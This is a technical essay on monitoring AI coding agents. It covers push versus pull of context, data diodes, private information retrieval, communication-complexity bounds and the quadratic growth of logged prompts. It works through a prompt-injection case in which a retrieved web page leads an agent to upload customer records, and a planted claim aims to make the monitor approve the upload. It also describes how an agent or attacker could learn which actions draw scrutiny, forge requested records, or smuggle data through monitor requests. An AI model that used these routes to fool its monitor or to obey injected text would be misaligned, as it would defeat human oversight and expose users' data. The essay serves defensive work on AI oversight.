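# Sending an AI monitor everything in advance, or letting it fetch context on demand

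## What an AI monitor is sent and what it could ask for

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that calls tools and acts on their results. People use agents to write software, search the web and move files, often without checking each step. A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads records of an agent's behaviour and flags harmful or unauthorised actions. Whether an action is harmful can depend on something much earlier, such as an instruction from the user. The agent's side can send the monitor all the earlier material in advance, or the monitor can fetch what it needs when a doubtful action comes up. Some monitors can't fetch anything because they have no channel for requests.

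### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program that runs the agent sends the model a prompt containing the model's instructions, the available tools, the permissions that apply, the agent's working folder and, at the end, the user's request. The model answers with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to run a command that lists the files in a folder. If the answer is a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt to the model. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user.

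A call is one request to the model together with its response. An item is a single message, tool call, tool output or retrieved document. A turn runs from a user's message to the agent's final reply. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so a session with only five or six user messages may run to several hundred calls.

Codex sends the whole list with every request so that it does not rely on OpenAI's servers to store earlier requests. Anyone who records the prompts therefore collects the same items repeatedly, and the recorded volume grows much faster than the conversation. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, when the list passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter one that represents the conversation so far, partly in encrypted form. After this step, called compaction, the latest prompt may no longer contain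 the user's own words from an early turn, so a monitor that reads only that prompt may miss them.

### A customer file at call 180

Suppose that at call 180 of a 200-call session, a coding agent uploads a file of customer records to an address outside the company. Two histories could explain the upload. In the authorised history, the user asked for it in turn 3, because an outside contractor needed the records, and gave the address. In the injected history, the user never asked for it, but the agent had earlier retrieved a web page containing an instruction to send the file there. This is prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them.

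In both histories, the agent spends the last few calls before the upload finding the file, compressing it and composing the upload command. A monitor that receives only calls 175 to 180 gets the same records whether the agent is doing the job as requested or stealing data, so any verdict it reaches will be wrong for one of the histories.

An earlier alarm would not help either. In a typical monitor prompt from *Back to Basics* (2026), a model's task is to compare the agent's tool calls with the software task it was given and return a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Under another prompt in the paper, merely accessing available information is never suspicious, even if the information is sensitive. Suspicion starts when the agent shares it externally or puts it to some other nefarious use. By that standard, nothing the agent does with the customer file before call 180 is suspicious.

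### What counts as context, and how much of it arrives

The context of an action is every other item that could change the verdict on it. For the upload, this includes the user's message in turn 3, the web page, and any tool output that shows whether the file holds real customer records or test data. It would not normally include a routine listing of source files at call 40. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* that the evidence for judging an agent's decisions is spread over messages, tool results and intermediate files. In one of their examples, an agent drops incomplete records from a dataset. This may be reasonable, but it changes the population that the analysis describes, and a reviewer has to connect several items to notice the change.

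Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that monitors the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and checks its riskier actions, such as shell commands and web fetches, before they are executed. A fast first stage answers yes or no, and a slower second stage reasons in writing about whatever the first stage flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent's arguments cannot lead to a bad decision, and it removes tool outputs because hostile instructions can enter through them. The second stage receives the same material as the first, with only the final instruction changed, so it gets no further context on the actions it reviews. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the classifier now runs by default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

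A monitor outside the agent's own program depends on telemetry, the records that the agent's side emits. These often omit the content of the conversation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open standard for recording model calls, leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are often large and considered sensitive. Developers can choose to record this content in full in the telemetry, or store it elsewhere and include a reference to it.

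Claude Code similarly redacts prompts and tool content until someone turns them on, according to Anthropic's documentation on monitoring usage. Even then, it cuts long values, by default at 60 KB. Under the default settings, a monitor would see that a shell command ran at call 180, whether it succeeded, how long it took, and the size of its input and result, but not the address the file was sent to.

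### Push, pull and the one-way link

Data can be pushed, meaning the sender decides what to send and when, or pulled, meaning the receiver requests a particular item. Claude Code can push its usage figures (counts of things like sessions, tokens and lines of code) to a collector, or offer them at a local address where Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program, can pull them. It pushes the events and traces that contain prompts and tool outputs.

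*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes what an evaluator could gain by fetching context on demand. A passive judge has only the answer under review and the context supplied with it. That material does not include workspace files, database records or live web pages, and a result that looks complete may be inconsistent with them. An evaluator with two-way access to the systems in which the agent worked could reread the files, query the database or repeat a critical step before giving a verdict.

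A one-way link carries data from the agent's side to the monitor's side and nothing back, so the monitor cannot request more context. The hardware form is the data diode. *Data Diode*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a device that "allows data to travel only in one direction".

In *Secure Data Export and Auditing using Data Diodes*, Jones and Bowersox designed a data diode for voting systems with no reverse channel, even for acknowledging receipt. They rejected USB, FireWire and Ethernet because all three need signals in both directions at a low level, even when the application above only sends. They chose an old RS-232 serial port, partly because a person with rudimentary knowledge of electronics could check it. Ordinary telemetry pushed over an office network is not a one-way link in this sense. The sender starts the transfer, but the connection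 could carry a request back if somebody wrote the software for it.

Organisations accept the restriction for security. GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), a section of the New Zealand government's information security manual, explains that incoming and outgoing data need separate paths, which makes it much harder for an attacker to use the same path to launch an attack and carry information out. Uptime Intelligence's *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity* (2026) recommends diodes for getting live readings out of the protected networks that control power and cooling in data centres, and warns that a read-only software interface does not prevent every compromise.

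None of these examples involves an AI monitor, and a monitor can be unable to ask for more context even when no special hardware blocks it. Claude Code's classifier can return a refusal to the agent as a tool result, but Anthropic doesn't describe the classifier using that path to request more context. Even the refusal could not reach the agent if the monitor were behind a true diode. The monitor could alert staff on its own side, but someone else would have to stop the upload.

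### Whom a monitor could ask

A monitor could request a missing item from the agent, from the host that runs and logs the agent, or from a store on the monitor's side of the link. A one-way link blocks only some of these requests.

The monitor could ask the agent, the most direct source, why it is sending the file and who told it to. But the agent is also the one under suspicion, and in one of Anthropic's examples it might claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. After compaction, the agent may no longer have the original item, and even an honest answer would then rest on a summary.

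The host is the machine that runs the loop. It holds the conversation as the surrounding program assembled it, and Claude Code keeps a transcript of each session. Anthropic's documentation also describes a setting under which Claude Code writes every full request to a file and puts only the file's location in the telemetry. Only a monitor that can reach the host can open the file, so the location is useless to a monitor behind a one-way link. The host's log has the advantage of being written by ordinary software rather than by the model, but an agent with permission to run commands on the same machine might be able to alter it.

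A side store is storage on the monitor's side of the link. The agent's side pushes data to it, and the monitor can query it without contacting the agent. Industrial networks already have something close to this, which NIST calls a *unidirectional gateway*. It combines hardware that physically cannot send information back to the source network with software that replicates databases, so that people on the receiving side can consult a copy. OpenTelemetry's option of storing content elsewhere and sending references could also produce a side store if the operator puts the storage on the monitor's side. If the storage sits with the agent's host, the monitor has to fetch the content across the link.

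### The argument for sending everything

The case for transmitting the whole conversation in advance has three premises.

1. The verdict on an action can depend on any earlier item.
2. A monitor without a return channel cannot say which item it needs.
3. The sender cannot predict which item it will be.

Therefore the sender must transmit everything, or some verdicts will rest on less than the monitor needed.

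"Everything" here means one copy of each item, since repeated copies add no evidence. The conclusion also does not imply that a monitor with the full record will judge correctly. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows that some violations are differences between two runs of a system, so the record of a single run cannot prove them, however capable the monitor is.

The first premise requires only that an early item can be decisive, and in the customer-file case it is. Anthropic's experience also supports it. When Anthropic tried giving a classifier only tool calls, the classifier blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. A monitor would make the same mistake in the authorised history if it never saw turn 3. The deployed version let through 17% of a small sample of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier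 had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's earlier words authorised the action. The objection to the premise is that many actions can be judged with very little context. Anthropic reports that its classifier rarely needs tool outputs because, for example, posting a project's secret settings to an outside address goes against the user's intent whatever prompted it.

The second premise is nearly the definition of a one-way link. But it is false if the monitor can request the item from a side store that already has it.

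The third premise rests on timing. When the web page arrives, nothing marks it as the cause of an upload many calls later, so a sender that filters items as they come in has no reason to prefer it to the other pages the agent has read. A sender that waits until call 180 can look back over the session, but it would have to do most of the monitor's work itself to pick out the deciding item. The deciding evidence may also be split between items. Suppose the user had written in turn 3 that the file should go to the address on the contractor's contact page. The permission would be in a user message and the address in a tool output, and a monitor that received only the message could not tell whether the agent had used the right address. Anthropic accepts this kind of limitation. Its classifier does not receive tool outputs, so it cannot tell whether the agent found the name of a job in a query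 result or made it up. One objection to the premise is that a sender may only need to predict the right kind of item. In Anthropic's tests on overeager actions, a classifier given user messages and tool calls did better than one that also received the agent's prose and the tool outputs.

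## What a request for context reveals, and what doing without one costs

At call 180 in the customer-file case, a monitor that could request context would fetch the user's message from turn 3, read it, and either allow the upload or raise an alarm. The request would be short and return only one item. But it would also be a message sent into the watched system, where somebody may read it.

### What a request reveals

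Suppose the host receives a request for the user's message from turn 3 one second after the agent composes the upload command. Anyone who sees the request learns that the monitor is treating the upload as possibly unauthorized. A request for the web page would instead point to a possible injection. If requests follow only some actions, an action that draws no request has probably passed, so an attacker who steers the agent can try mild variants of an action over many sessions and learn which ones trigger requests.

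How much of this reaches the agent depends on what handles the request. If the monitor questions the agent directly, the question becomes part of the agent's prompt. If ordinary software on the host answers from a log, the agent doesn't have to see anything, although an agent with permission to run commands on that machine might notice that something had opened the log.

A request also needs a program on the agent's side that accepts outside input and acts on it. An attacker who takes over the monitor can send that program malformed requests designed to exploit a flaw in it. Even well-formed requests can carry data. Choosing one of 200 records conveys about 7.6 bits, so 1,000 requests could move nearly a kilobyte from the monitor's side to the agent's side, enough for several encryption keys. This matters most when one monitor watches many agents and holds sensitive material from all of them.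 The attacker may not have to break in, because the monitor may read web pages the agent retrieved, and text on one of those pages might cause it to make particular requests.

Fetching context on demand also lets the watched side write its answer after learning what the monitor doubts. In the injected history, an agent that controlled the reply could invent a message in which the user asks for the upload and gives the address. That would be harder if the host had pushed a copy of turn 3 when the user typed it, long before the upload. A sender can push a false record too, but the forger has to know in advance which record will matter.

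### What a one-way link removes and what it leaves

A monitor on the receiving end of a one-way link cannot send requests, so it reveals nothing through them. It also cannot send commands to refuse the upload, pause the agent or switch on more detailed logging. The receiver cannot acknowledge a record, ask for a lost one again, tell the sender to slow down, or exchange messages to agree on an encryption key. Whoever installs the link therefore has to set the sending rate, the encryption key and any repeat transmissions in advance. A lost record cannot be recovered over the link unless the sender repeats it unprompted.

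A data diode does not block content that the agent's side pushes to the monitor, and some of that content may be hostile. In the injected history, the web page reaches the monitor word for word. Besides the instruction to the agent, the page could contain a claim, aimed at any model that reviews the session, that the security staff have approved the upload. The diode lets this text through because it travels in the permitted direction, and if the monitor treats the claim as true, it will allow the upload.

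The one-way link does stop a deceived monitor from sending instructions or stolen data back. But if the monitor can also close alerts or write to a store on its own side, it can misuse those powers. The link does not prevent that misuse, but Anthropic's decision to withhold tool outputs from its classifier addresses the danger.

A one-way link also does nothing about records that the sender falsifies or omits, and it doesn't keep the customer data confidential once it reaches the monitor's side. It still leaves a path back to the agent, because if staff suspend the agent after an alert, the agent's side learns that something about the session looked wrong. Any organisation that acts on its alerts has this return path, though it is slow and a person decides what goes through it.

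### Asking without revealing the question

A monitor with a two-way link might try to hide which item it wants. *Private Information Retrieval*, which Chor, Goldreich and colleagues first presented in 1995, studies the same problem for an investor who looks up a share price and does not want the database's operator to know which share. In its model, the database is a string of n bits and the user wants the bit at position i. The server must learn nothing about i, even with unlimited computing power, so the probability of any given query must be the same whichever position the user wants.

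With a single server, the user and server must exchange at least n bits, even over many messages, so no method uses less communication than asking for the whole database. Without the privacy condition, log₂ n + 1 bits would be enough, because the user could send the position and the server could return the bit.

A database of two one-bit records shows why. It has four possible contents: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose that fewer than four different exchanges between user and server are possible when the user wants record 1. Then at least two of the contents, say 10 and 11, can lead to the same exchange. The user can still get the right answer, because record 1 is the same in both. But the same exchange must also be possible when the user wants record 2, or else the server could rule out record 2 on seeing it. In that case the exchange fits both 10 and 11, so any answer the user gives for record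 2 is wrong for one of them. The same argument applies to a database of n bits, which has 2ⁿ possible contents. There must be at least 2ⁿ possible exchanges, and telling that many apart takes n bits.

A perfectly secret request from the monitor to the host therefore uses as much traffic as having the host push everything. Pushing everything is private because the host does the same thing whichever item the monitor needs.

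Chor and colleagues found that storing copies of the database on two or more servers can reduce the traffic, if the servers do not compare the queries they receive. Their simplest scheme uses the exclusive-or, an operation that returns 1 if an odd number of its input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

1. The user picks a random set of positions, in effect tossing a coin for each, and sends the set to one server.
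2. The user sends the other server the same set with the wanted position switched, so that it is added if it was absent and removed if it was present.
3. Each server returns the exclusive-or of the bits in its set.
4. The user takes the exclusive-or of the two replies. Every position that appears in both sets cancels out, which leaves the wanted bit.

Suppose the records are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and a user wants the third. If the random set is {1, 4}, one server XORs records 1 and 4, which are both 1, and returns 0. The other server receives {1, 3, 4}, XORs three 1s, and returns 1. The user XORs the two replies to get 1, the third record, and each server has seen only a random set.

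Describing a set of positions takes n bits, so this scheme saves nothing when each record is a single bit. A more elaborate two-server scheme reduces the traffic to the order of the cube root of n. The simple scheme works well when the records are long, because the description of the set doesn't grow with them. Suppose the customer-file session has left 200 records, one for each call, each padded to 4,000 bytes. A plain request and its reply take about 4,001 bytes, the simple scheme takes about 8,050, and sending everything takes 800,000.

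The weak point is the assumption that the servers do not collude, since anyone who sees both sets can find the single position where they differ. The paper defends this assumption on commercial grounds, arguing that a provider caught violating its customers' privacy would suffer severe damage, like a bank caught in fraud. That reasoning does not apply to an agent under suspicion, or to an intruder who controls the machines it runs on. The second copy would have to be stored where neither could reach it. But if the operator stores a full copy on the monitor's side, the monitor can read it there and has no need to hide its question from the agent's host.

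*Replication is not needed* (Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky, 1997) describes a scheme that needs only one server because it weakens the privacy condition. The exchanges can differ according to the record the user wants, as long as the server cannot feasibly tell the difference. The two-record argument does not apply to this scheme, because it relied on every exchange being possible for every record. The scheme assumes that no practical computer can solve the quadratic residuosity problem, which is to decide whether a number leaves the same remainder as some perfect square when each is divided by a large number whose prime factors are secret. Traffic grows as n^ε, where the designer can choose any exponent ε above zero.

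All these schemes hide which record the user wants, but the server still sees when a request arrives. The request may even be more conspicuous than an ordinary one because of the work it requires. Beimel, Ishai and Malkin (2004) observed that in the protocols known at the time, retrieving even a single bit required the servers to do work at least proportional to the size of the whole database. A monitor could hide when it needs context by making a request after every call. With the two-server scheme and the record sizes above, 200 such requests would transfer about 1.6 million bytes, twice as much as sending everything once.

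Keeping the request private also doesn't ensure that the answer is accurate. If somebody on the agent's side has already altered the stored copy of turn 3, the request retrieves the altered copy. Every one of these schemes still needs a program on the agent's side that accepts input.

### What a receiver pays for silence

A monitor behind a one-way link cannot request context. Communication complexity is the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something, and its INDEX problem models this situation. A sender holds n bits and a receiver holds a position i. The sender transmits a single message without knowing i, and the receiver must then output the bit at position i.

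The problem would be trivial if the receiver could send messages to the sender. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) explain that the receiver would send i, which takes about log₂ n bits, and the sender would answer. Eight bits are enough to identify any of 200 records, since 2⁸ is 256.

If a receiver cannot send requests and must always answer correctly, the sender has to send all n bits. Suppose the sender used at most 199 bits for 200 one-bit records. There would be fewer possible messages than possible sets of records, so two different sets would produce the same message. If the receiver needed a record that differs between those sets, it would give the same answer for both and be wrong for one of them. The monitor that received only calls 175 to 180 was in this position, because two different histories fitted those calls.

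Even if the receiver may make occasional mistakes, the message must still grow in proportion to n. This holds for any fixed error rate below one half, even when sender and receiver share random numbers. *Cores Characterize the One-Pass Streaming Complexity of CSPs* (2026) credits this general result to Ablayev and to Kremer, Nisan and Ron. In *On Randomized One-Round Communication Complexity* (1999), Kremer, Nisan and Ron also showed that the length of a single message depends heavily on who sends it. The party with the position needs to send on the order of log n bits, while the party with the records needs to send on the order of n.

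The exact form of the bound is (1 − H(δ))n bits, where δ is the error rate and

H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ).

H(δ) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a yes-or-no event that happens with probability δ. It rises from 0 when δ is 0 to 1 when δ is one half, the error rate of guessing by coin toss.

To prove the bound, let the n records be independent fair coin tosses, so the receiver starts with n bits of uncertainty about them. After reading the message, it can answer correctly about any one record with probability at least 1 − δ, so by Fano's inequality its remaining uncertainty about that record is at most H(δ) bits. Its uncertainty about all the records together is at most the sum of its uncertainties about each one, which is at most H(δ)n bits. The message has therefore removed at least (1 − H(δ))n bits of uncertainty. A message of m bits can remove at most m bits, so m must be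 at least (1 − H(δ))n.

For 200 one-bit records, the middle column below gives the bound, rounded up. The right-hand column gives the requirement for a cruder method, in which the sender transmits a random selection of the records exactly and the receiver guesses the rest by coin toss.

| Error rate allowed | Least possible message, in bits | Random selection, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 200 |
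| 1% | 184 | 196 |
| 5% | 143 | 180 |
| 10% | 107 | 160 |
| 25% | 38 | 100 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

A monitor that accepts a wrong answer about one record in ten still needs more than half of the full amount. Clever encoding can save the difference between the columns. *Getting almost all the bits from a quantum random access code* (Lin and de Wolf, 2025) recounts that ordinary messages can come within a term of order log n of the bound, and that Nayak proved the bound even for messages of quantum bits. So the middle column is close to what a sender can achieve when n is large, though for 200 bits the extra term could be noticeable.

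Nayak's bound also covers private requests to a single server. *Optimal lower bounds for quantum automata and random access codes* points out that if the exchange reveals nothing about which record the receiver wanted, the receiver could use what it then holds to recover any other record just as well. What it holds must therefore be as large as an INDEX message, so being able to ask doesn't reduce how much a monitor must receive if it has to keep its question perfectly secret.

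Already having the earlier records doesn't help the monitor either, if the records are unrelated to one another. *Sample Complexity Bounds on Differentially Private Learning via Communication Complexity* (2014) uses the same kind of accounting for a version of INDEX in which the receiver knows every bit before position i.

The bound applies to memory as well as to links. A program that reads a stream once and keeps only notes is in the receiver's position when a question comes up later, because the notes are its only message from the earlier part of the stream. *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) applies this argument to transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer keeps a cache with an entry for every token, or fragment of text, it has read, and engineers have devised many ways to shrink that cache. In the proof,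 the sender writes its bits into the cache entries, and the receiver supplies a query that concentrates the network's attention on one entry and reads off the bit. A much smaller cache that still gave approximately correct results on every input would therefore solve INDEX with a shorter message than the bound allows. Haris and Onak conclude that cache compression has to exploit structure in the particular data. This limits a monitor that follows a session with a fixed amount of memory, even if the agent's side sends it everything.

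### When a short message is enough

INDEX is a worst case because its records are incompressible and unrelated, and the receiver may need any of them. Real sessions differ in several ways, each of which can shorten the message.

Records are often predictable. If each of the 200 bits had only a 1% chance of being 1, the receiver's initial uncertainty would total about 16 bits instead of 200, and the sender could compress the records accordingly. Text in agents' logs also compresses well because it is repetitive. But a receiver that cannot request specific records still needs all of them in compressed form. In the example with 4,000-byte records, compressing them to a quarter of their size would leave 200,000 bytes to send, compared with about 1,000 for one record fetched on request.

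It may also be predictable which records will matter. Suppose that 90% of the monitor's questions concern 20 known records, perhaps the user's messages, and the other 10% are spread over the remaining 180. If the sender transmits only the 20 bits for the known records, the monitor has to guess in one case out of ten, and half of its guesses are right. The overall error rate is 5%. When every record was equally likely to matter, the bound for that error rate was 143 bits. Rules for sending part of the context rely on this kind of predictability. But the 5% is an average. When the deciding record is among the 180, the monitor is wrong half the time, and an attacker who knows the rule can plant the injected instruction there.

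The message can also be short if the sender knows the questions in advance, because it can then send the answers instead of the records. The answers to ten yes-or-no questions take ten bits, however long the session is. Even a large family of questions can need only a short message if the answers constrain one another. Kremer and colleagues measured this with the VC dimension, a concept from learning theory. Here it is the largest number of questions for which every combination of yes and no answers is possible. For 200 unrelated records, it is 200. For questions of the form "did the agent send out more than y bytes?", with any value of y, it is 1, because the answer cannot be yes for a higher limit and no for a lower one.

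When the records and the question are independent of each other, the message provably needs a length proportional to the VC dimension. The sender answers a random sample of possible questions. The receiver then finds any set of records that would give those answers and uses it to answer the real question. In the byte count example, the receiver learns that the total was above one limit and below another, which is enough to answer most questions.

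The record may not be independent of the monitor's question when someone is trying to evade the monitor. If an agent keeps its total just under the limit that the monitor will ask about, the record depends on the question, and the sampled answers may not settle it. Kremer and colleagues report that a constant number of bits is enough to compare two numbers in this way if they are independent, but that the worst case needs a number of bits proportional to the length of the numbers. The sender can avoid this problem by transmitting the exact total, which takes only a few bytes. There is no equally compact remedy for a question about the wording of any of 200 documents.

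A monitor can answer some questions about the whole record with very little communication. One example is checking whether its existing copy of the session matches the host's. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* calls the amount of communication this requires "shockingly low". If the two sides share random numbers, a constant number of bits is enough for any fixed error rate. The host can send the exclusive-or of a random selection of its bits, and the monitor can compute the exclusive-or of the same positions in its own copy. If the copies differ anywhere, the two results differ half the time. With 20 independent selections, a mismatch goes undetected about once in a million. Those 20 bits would not let a monitor without a copy read turn 3.

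In the customer-file case, the monitor has to check whether the user gave the address to which the agent is sending the file. Nobody can specify that check at turn 3, because the address in doubt doesn't appear until call 180. But the host could keep a running list of every outside address in the user's messages and send it with each action. The monitor could then use a few hundred bytes to check whether this address was on the list. The list would not show whether the user meant this file to go there, or had mentioned the address only to say that nothing should.

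## Why recorded conversations grow with the square of their length

A monitor that can't fetch context needs one copy of every record, but recorded prompts repeat the same items call after call. Codex resends the whole conversation with each call, and *Pull* (2026) reports that this is the default for all mainstream interfaces for calling language models.

### Adding up the calls

A model call is stateless if the server keeps nothing from one request to the next. The agent's program must then supply the whole history each time. Suppose every call carries a fixed prompt of S tokens, which contains the instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's first request. Suppose also that each call adds d tokens of new material, made up of the model's output and the result of any tool it used. The first call sends S tokens, the second sends S + d, and the third sends S + 2d. Call number k sends

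S + (k − 1)d.

Over n calls, the fixed prompt contributes nS tokens. The added material contributes d × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)), and the numbers in the brackets add up to n(n − 1)/2. The total is therefore

nS + dn(n − 1)/2.

The distinct content is only S + nd, because each call adds its d tokens once.

With S = 10,000, d = 2,000 and n = 200, the fixed prompt adds 2 million tokens and the growing history adds 39.8 million. The agent sends 41.8 million tokens in total, of which 410,000 are distinct, a ratio of about 102. The table gives the totals for other session lengths.

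| Calls | Tokens sent | Distinct tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | 30,000 | 6 |
| 50 | 2.95 million | 110,000 | 27 |
| 100 | 10.9 million | 210,000 | 52 |
| 200 | 41.8 million | 410,000 | 102 |
| 400 | 163.6 million | 810,000 | 202 |

Going from 200 calls to 400 roughly doubles the distinct content and roughly quadruples the tokens sent. The fixed prompt makes up most of the tokens sent only in short sessions, and in this example the resent history exceeds it after 11 calls. In a long session, the ratio of tokens sent to distinct content is close to n/2, whatever the values of S and d.

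Real items vary in size, and a large one adds more to the total the earlier it arrives. If an agent retrieves a 10,000-token web page at call 20 of a 200-call session, it sends the page again with each of the 180 remaining calls, which adds 1.8 million tokens. The same page retrieved at call 190 would add only 100,000.

### Sessions in practice

*Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026) analyses public records of agents working on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. The median session made 42 calls, and each turn added about 350 tokens. By the formula, those turns add 14,700 distinct tokens, and resending them uses about 301,000 tokens.

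Everyday work involves much longer prompts. *TraceLab* (2026) describes a dataset of developers using Claude Code and Codex. *TokTier* (2026) counts 4,265 sessions by 43 developers in it, with 357,161 model calls and 54.90 billion input tokens. The median Claude Code call carried 126,180 tokens that the provider had already cached and added 857 new ones. *TokTier* also reports the median ratio of a call's total input to its new input, which is 155 for Claude Code and 119 for Codex.

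Over the whole dataset the same ratio is only about 23, because 2.34 billion tokens count as new. A few calls add very large amounts, and some of the "new" text is old text that had dropped out of the provider's cache, so the true ratio of tokens sent to distinct content is probably higher than 23. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports a larger load from one company's use of Claude Code, at about 480,000 prompt tokens per request.

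### Why Codex resent everything, and what caching saves

Bolin confirms that the amount of data Codex sends grows quadratically over a conversation. OpenAI's interface already let a client send the previous response's identifier instead of the history, which the server would then supply. Codex did not use this option in January 2026, partly because stateless requests are simpler for the provider to handle. Keeping the history on the server would also have conflicted with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement some customers had chosen under which OpenAI does not store their data. For these customers, the agent sends the model's earlier reasoning back in encrypted form, and OpenAI keeps only the decryption key. A monitor that records these requests therefore repeatedly receives some material it can't read.

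Bolin considers network traffic a smaller expense than running the model, so the Codex team concentrates on prompt caching. When a model reads a prompt, it computes intermediate results for every token. The provider keeps these results for a while, and if the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens, the model can reuse them and process only what follows. In the worked example, call 200 sends 408,000 tokens, but with a perfect cache the model processes only the last 2,000. Over the whole session, it processes 408,000 tokens instead of 41.8 million. That number grows in proportion to the number of calls, so Bolin describes the computation as linear. It isn't strictly linear, because the model still compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token rises somewhat as the conversation gets longer.

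Cached results can be reused only up to the first token that differs, so changing the list of tools near the start of the prompt makes the cached results for everything after it useless. An early version of Codex had this problem because it listed some tools in an inconsistent order. To preserve the cache when the agent's working folder or permissions change, Codex appends a message about the change instead of editing earlier messages. Keeping earlier messages unchanged also helps anyone who stores the recordings, because the repeated items are exact copies that software can find by hash.

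Pauses also affect how much of the prompt comes from the cache. *TraceLab* found that the cache supplied 97.5% of prompt tokens when a call followed a tool result, but 84.4% when it followed a user's message. In one session, ten minutes of user inactivity was enough to lose the cached history.

Caching does not change the number of bytes the agent sends. The server still has to convert the long resent text into tokens. *Taking Tokenization off the Host for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) is about the resulting delay, which becomes noticeable once caching has removed most of the other work. A recorder that copies the agent's requests also copies the full text, whether or not the provider had it cached.

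### How telemetry inherits the growth

Telemetry grows in the same way if the record of each call includes the model's full input. The OpenTelemetry conventions provide an optional field for this, `gen_ai.input.messages`, and define it as the chat history provided to the model. A developer who turns it on for the 200-call session gets 200 records, and the input field of the last one holds almost the whole conversation.

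Greptime (2026) traces this format to version 1.37 of the conventions. Earlier versions used a separate event for each message, which filled long conversations with small events that were hard to search and connect. The conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry now maintains them in a separate repository, according to *Moved*, a notice at their old address. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. The move did not change the field's definition in OpenTelemetry's registry.

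Tools apply the conventions differently. When a developer turns on content recording, the tracing tool CubePi records the full history with each model call, but its record of a turn contains only that turn's part of the conversation. Redpanda's *How Observability Works* describes a commercial system that records everything by default, including the full conversation context of model calls. Left on its default settings, Redpanda's system would build an archive that grows with the square of the conversation's length, while a tool that follows OpenTelemetry's defaults would record very little content.

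Some tools also store the same history twice within one record. Braintrust, a logging platform, used to keep messages both in a record's input and output fields and in its metadata. It has stopped doing this on the servers it hosts, but customers who run their own servers have to turn the change on. Storing everything twice would raise the 41.8 million tokens to 83.6 million, but the total would still grow with the square of the conversation's length.

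The longest records are also the most likely to exceed a size limit. OpenTelemetry warns that the content may be larger than the receiving system accepts, and it allows recording software to shorten individual messages. Records grow throughout the session, so those from around call 180, when the agent uploads the customer file, are more likely to lose material than those from around call 20.

An operator can measure how fast an archive grows without knowing how the software works. *The Hidden Footprint* (2026) proposes running an agent for 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps and plotting the logarithm of the stored volume against the logarithm of the number of steps. A slope of 1 means linear growth and a slope of 2 means quadratic growth. In the worked example, the slope is about 1.87 for the tokens sent and about 0.93 for the distinct content. The slope for tokens sent is below 2 because the fixed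 prompt still makes up a significant share of the tokens in the shorter runs.

### Compaction caps the history

Compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary, keeps the prompt from growing indefinitely. Suppose the agent in the worked example compacts its history whenever the next prompt would exceed 200,000 tokens, and each compaction leaves a 20,000-token prompt. The prompt reaches the limit at call 96, drops to 20,000 tokens at call 97, and then grows again. Over 200 calls, the agent sends about 20.5 million tokens instead of 41.8 million, not counting the requests that produce the summaries.

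Compaction saves more tokens as the session gets longer. The average prompt settles at about 110,000 tokens, so 2,000 calls take about 220 million tokens, compared with about 4 billion without compaction. The total now grows linearly with the number of calls, but it is still about 55 times the distinct content, because the average prompt is about 55 times as long as the material each call adds.

A lower limit would save more. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares resending the full conversation with a fixed budget of 4,000 tokens per turn, when each turn adds 500 tokens. Full resending takes about 6 times as many tokens after 100 turns and 13 times as many after 200.

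Compaction keeps what the agent still needs, which may differ from what a monitor needs. *TraceLite* (2026) reports that tool outputs that help an agent locate a fault become unnecessary once it starts editing the code. In the injected history, the web page with the planted instruction could seem just as unnecessary by call 180.

Redpanda's *See What Your Agent Did* describes markers that show where an agent compacted its history. Each marker gives the history's estimated size before and after, the number of messages dropped, and the number of tool results replaced. A monitor can use the marker to detect that the latest prompt is incomplete, but the marker does not restore what is missing. Markers appear only if the agent reports its compactions.

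### Sending only the new items

The agent can also avoid resending the history if the server keeps it. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced a mode based on WebSocket, a standard that keeps a two-way connection open between two programs. According to OpenAI's guide, the agent sends only the new items and the identifier of the previous response. The server holds the earlier state in memory for that connection and does not write it to disk, so the mode is compatible with Zero Data Retention. This removes one of the reasons Bolin gave for resending everything.

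Yu and Nathan (2026), in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API*, attribute the change to faster models. Earlier models produced about 65 tokens per second, so the time spent processing the history was easy to overlook. That time became a bottleneck when OpenAI prepared a model that could produce about 1,000 per second. Codex soon moved most of its traffic to the new mode, so Bolin's description of full resending no longer fits most Codex calls.

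InfoQ's *Stateful Continuation for AI Agents* reports measurements on three coding tasks with simulated tool results. With GPT-5.4, an agent that resent its history uploaded an average of 176 KB per task, while the WebSocket version uploaded 32 KB, or 82% less. In a typical ten-turn task, the full request grew from 2 KB to 38 KB, or about 4 KB per turn. With those values, the formula gives 200 KB, reasonably close to the measured average for tasks that mostly ran for 8 to 11 turns.

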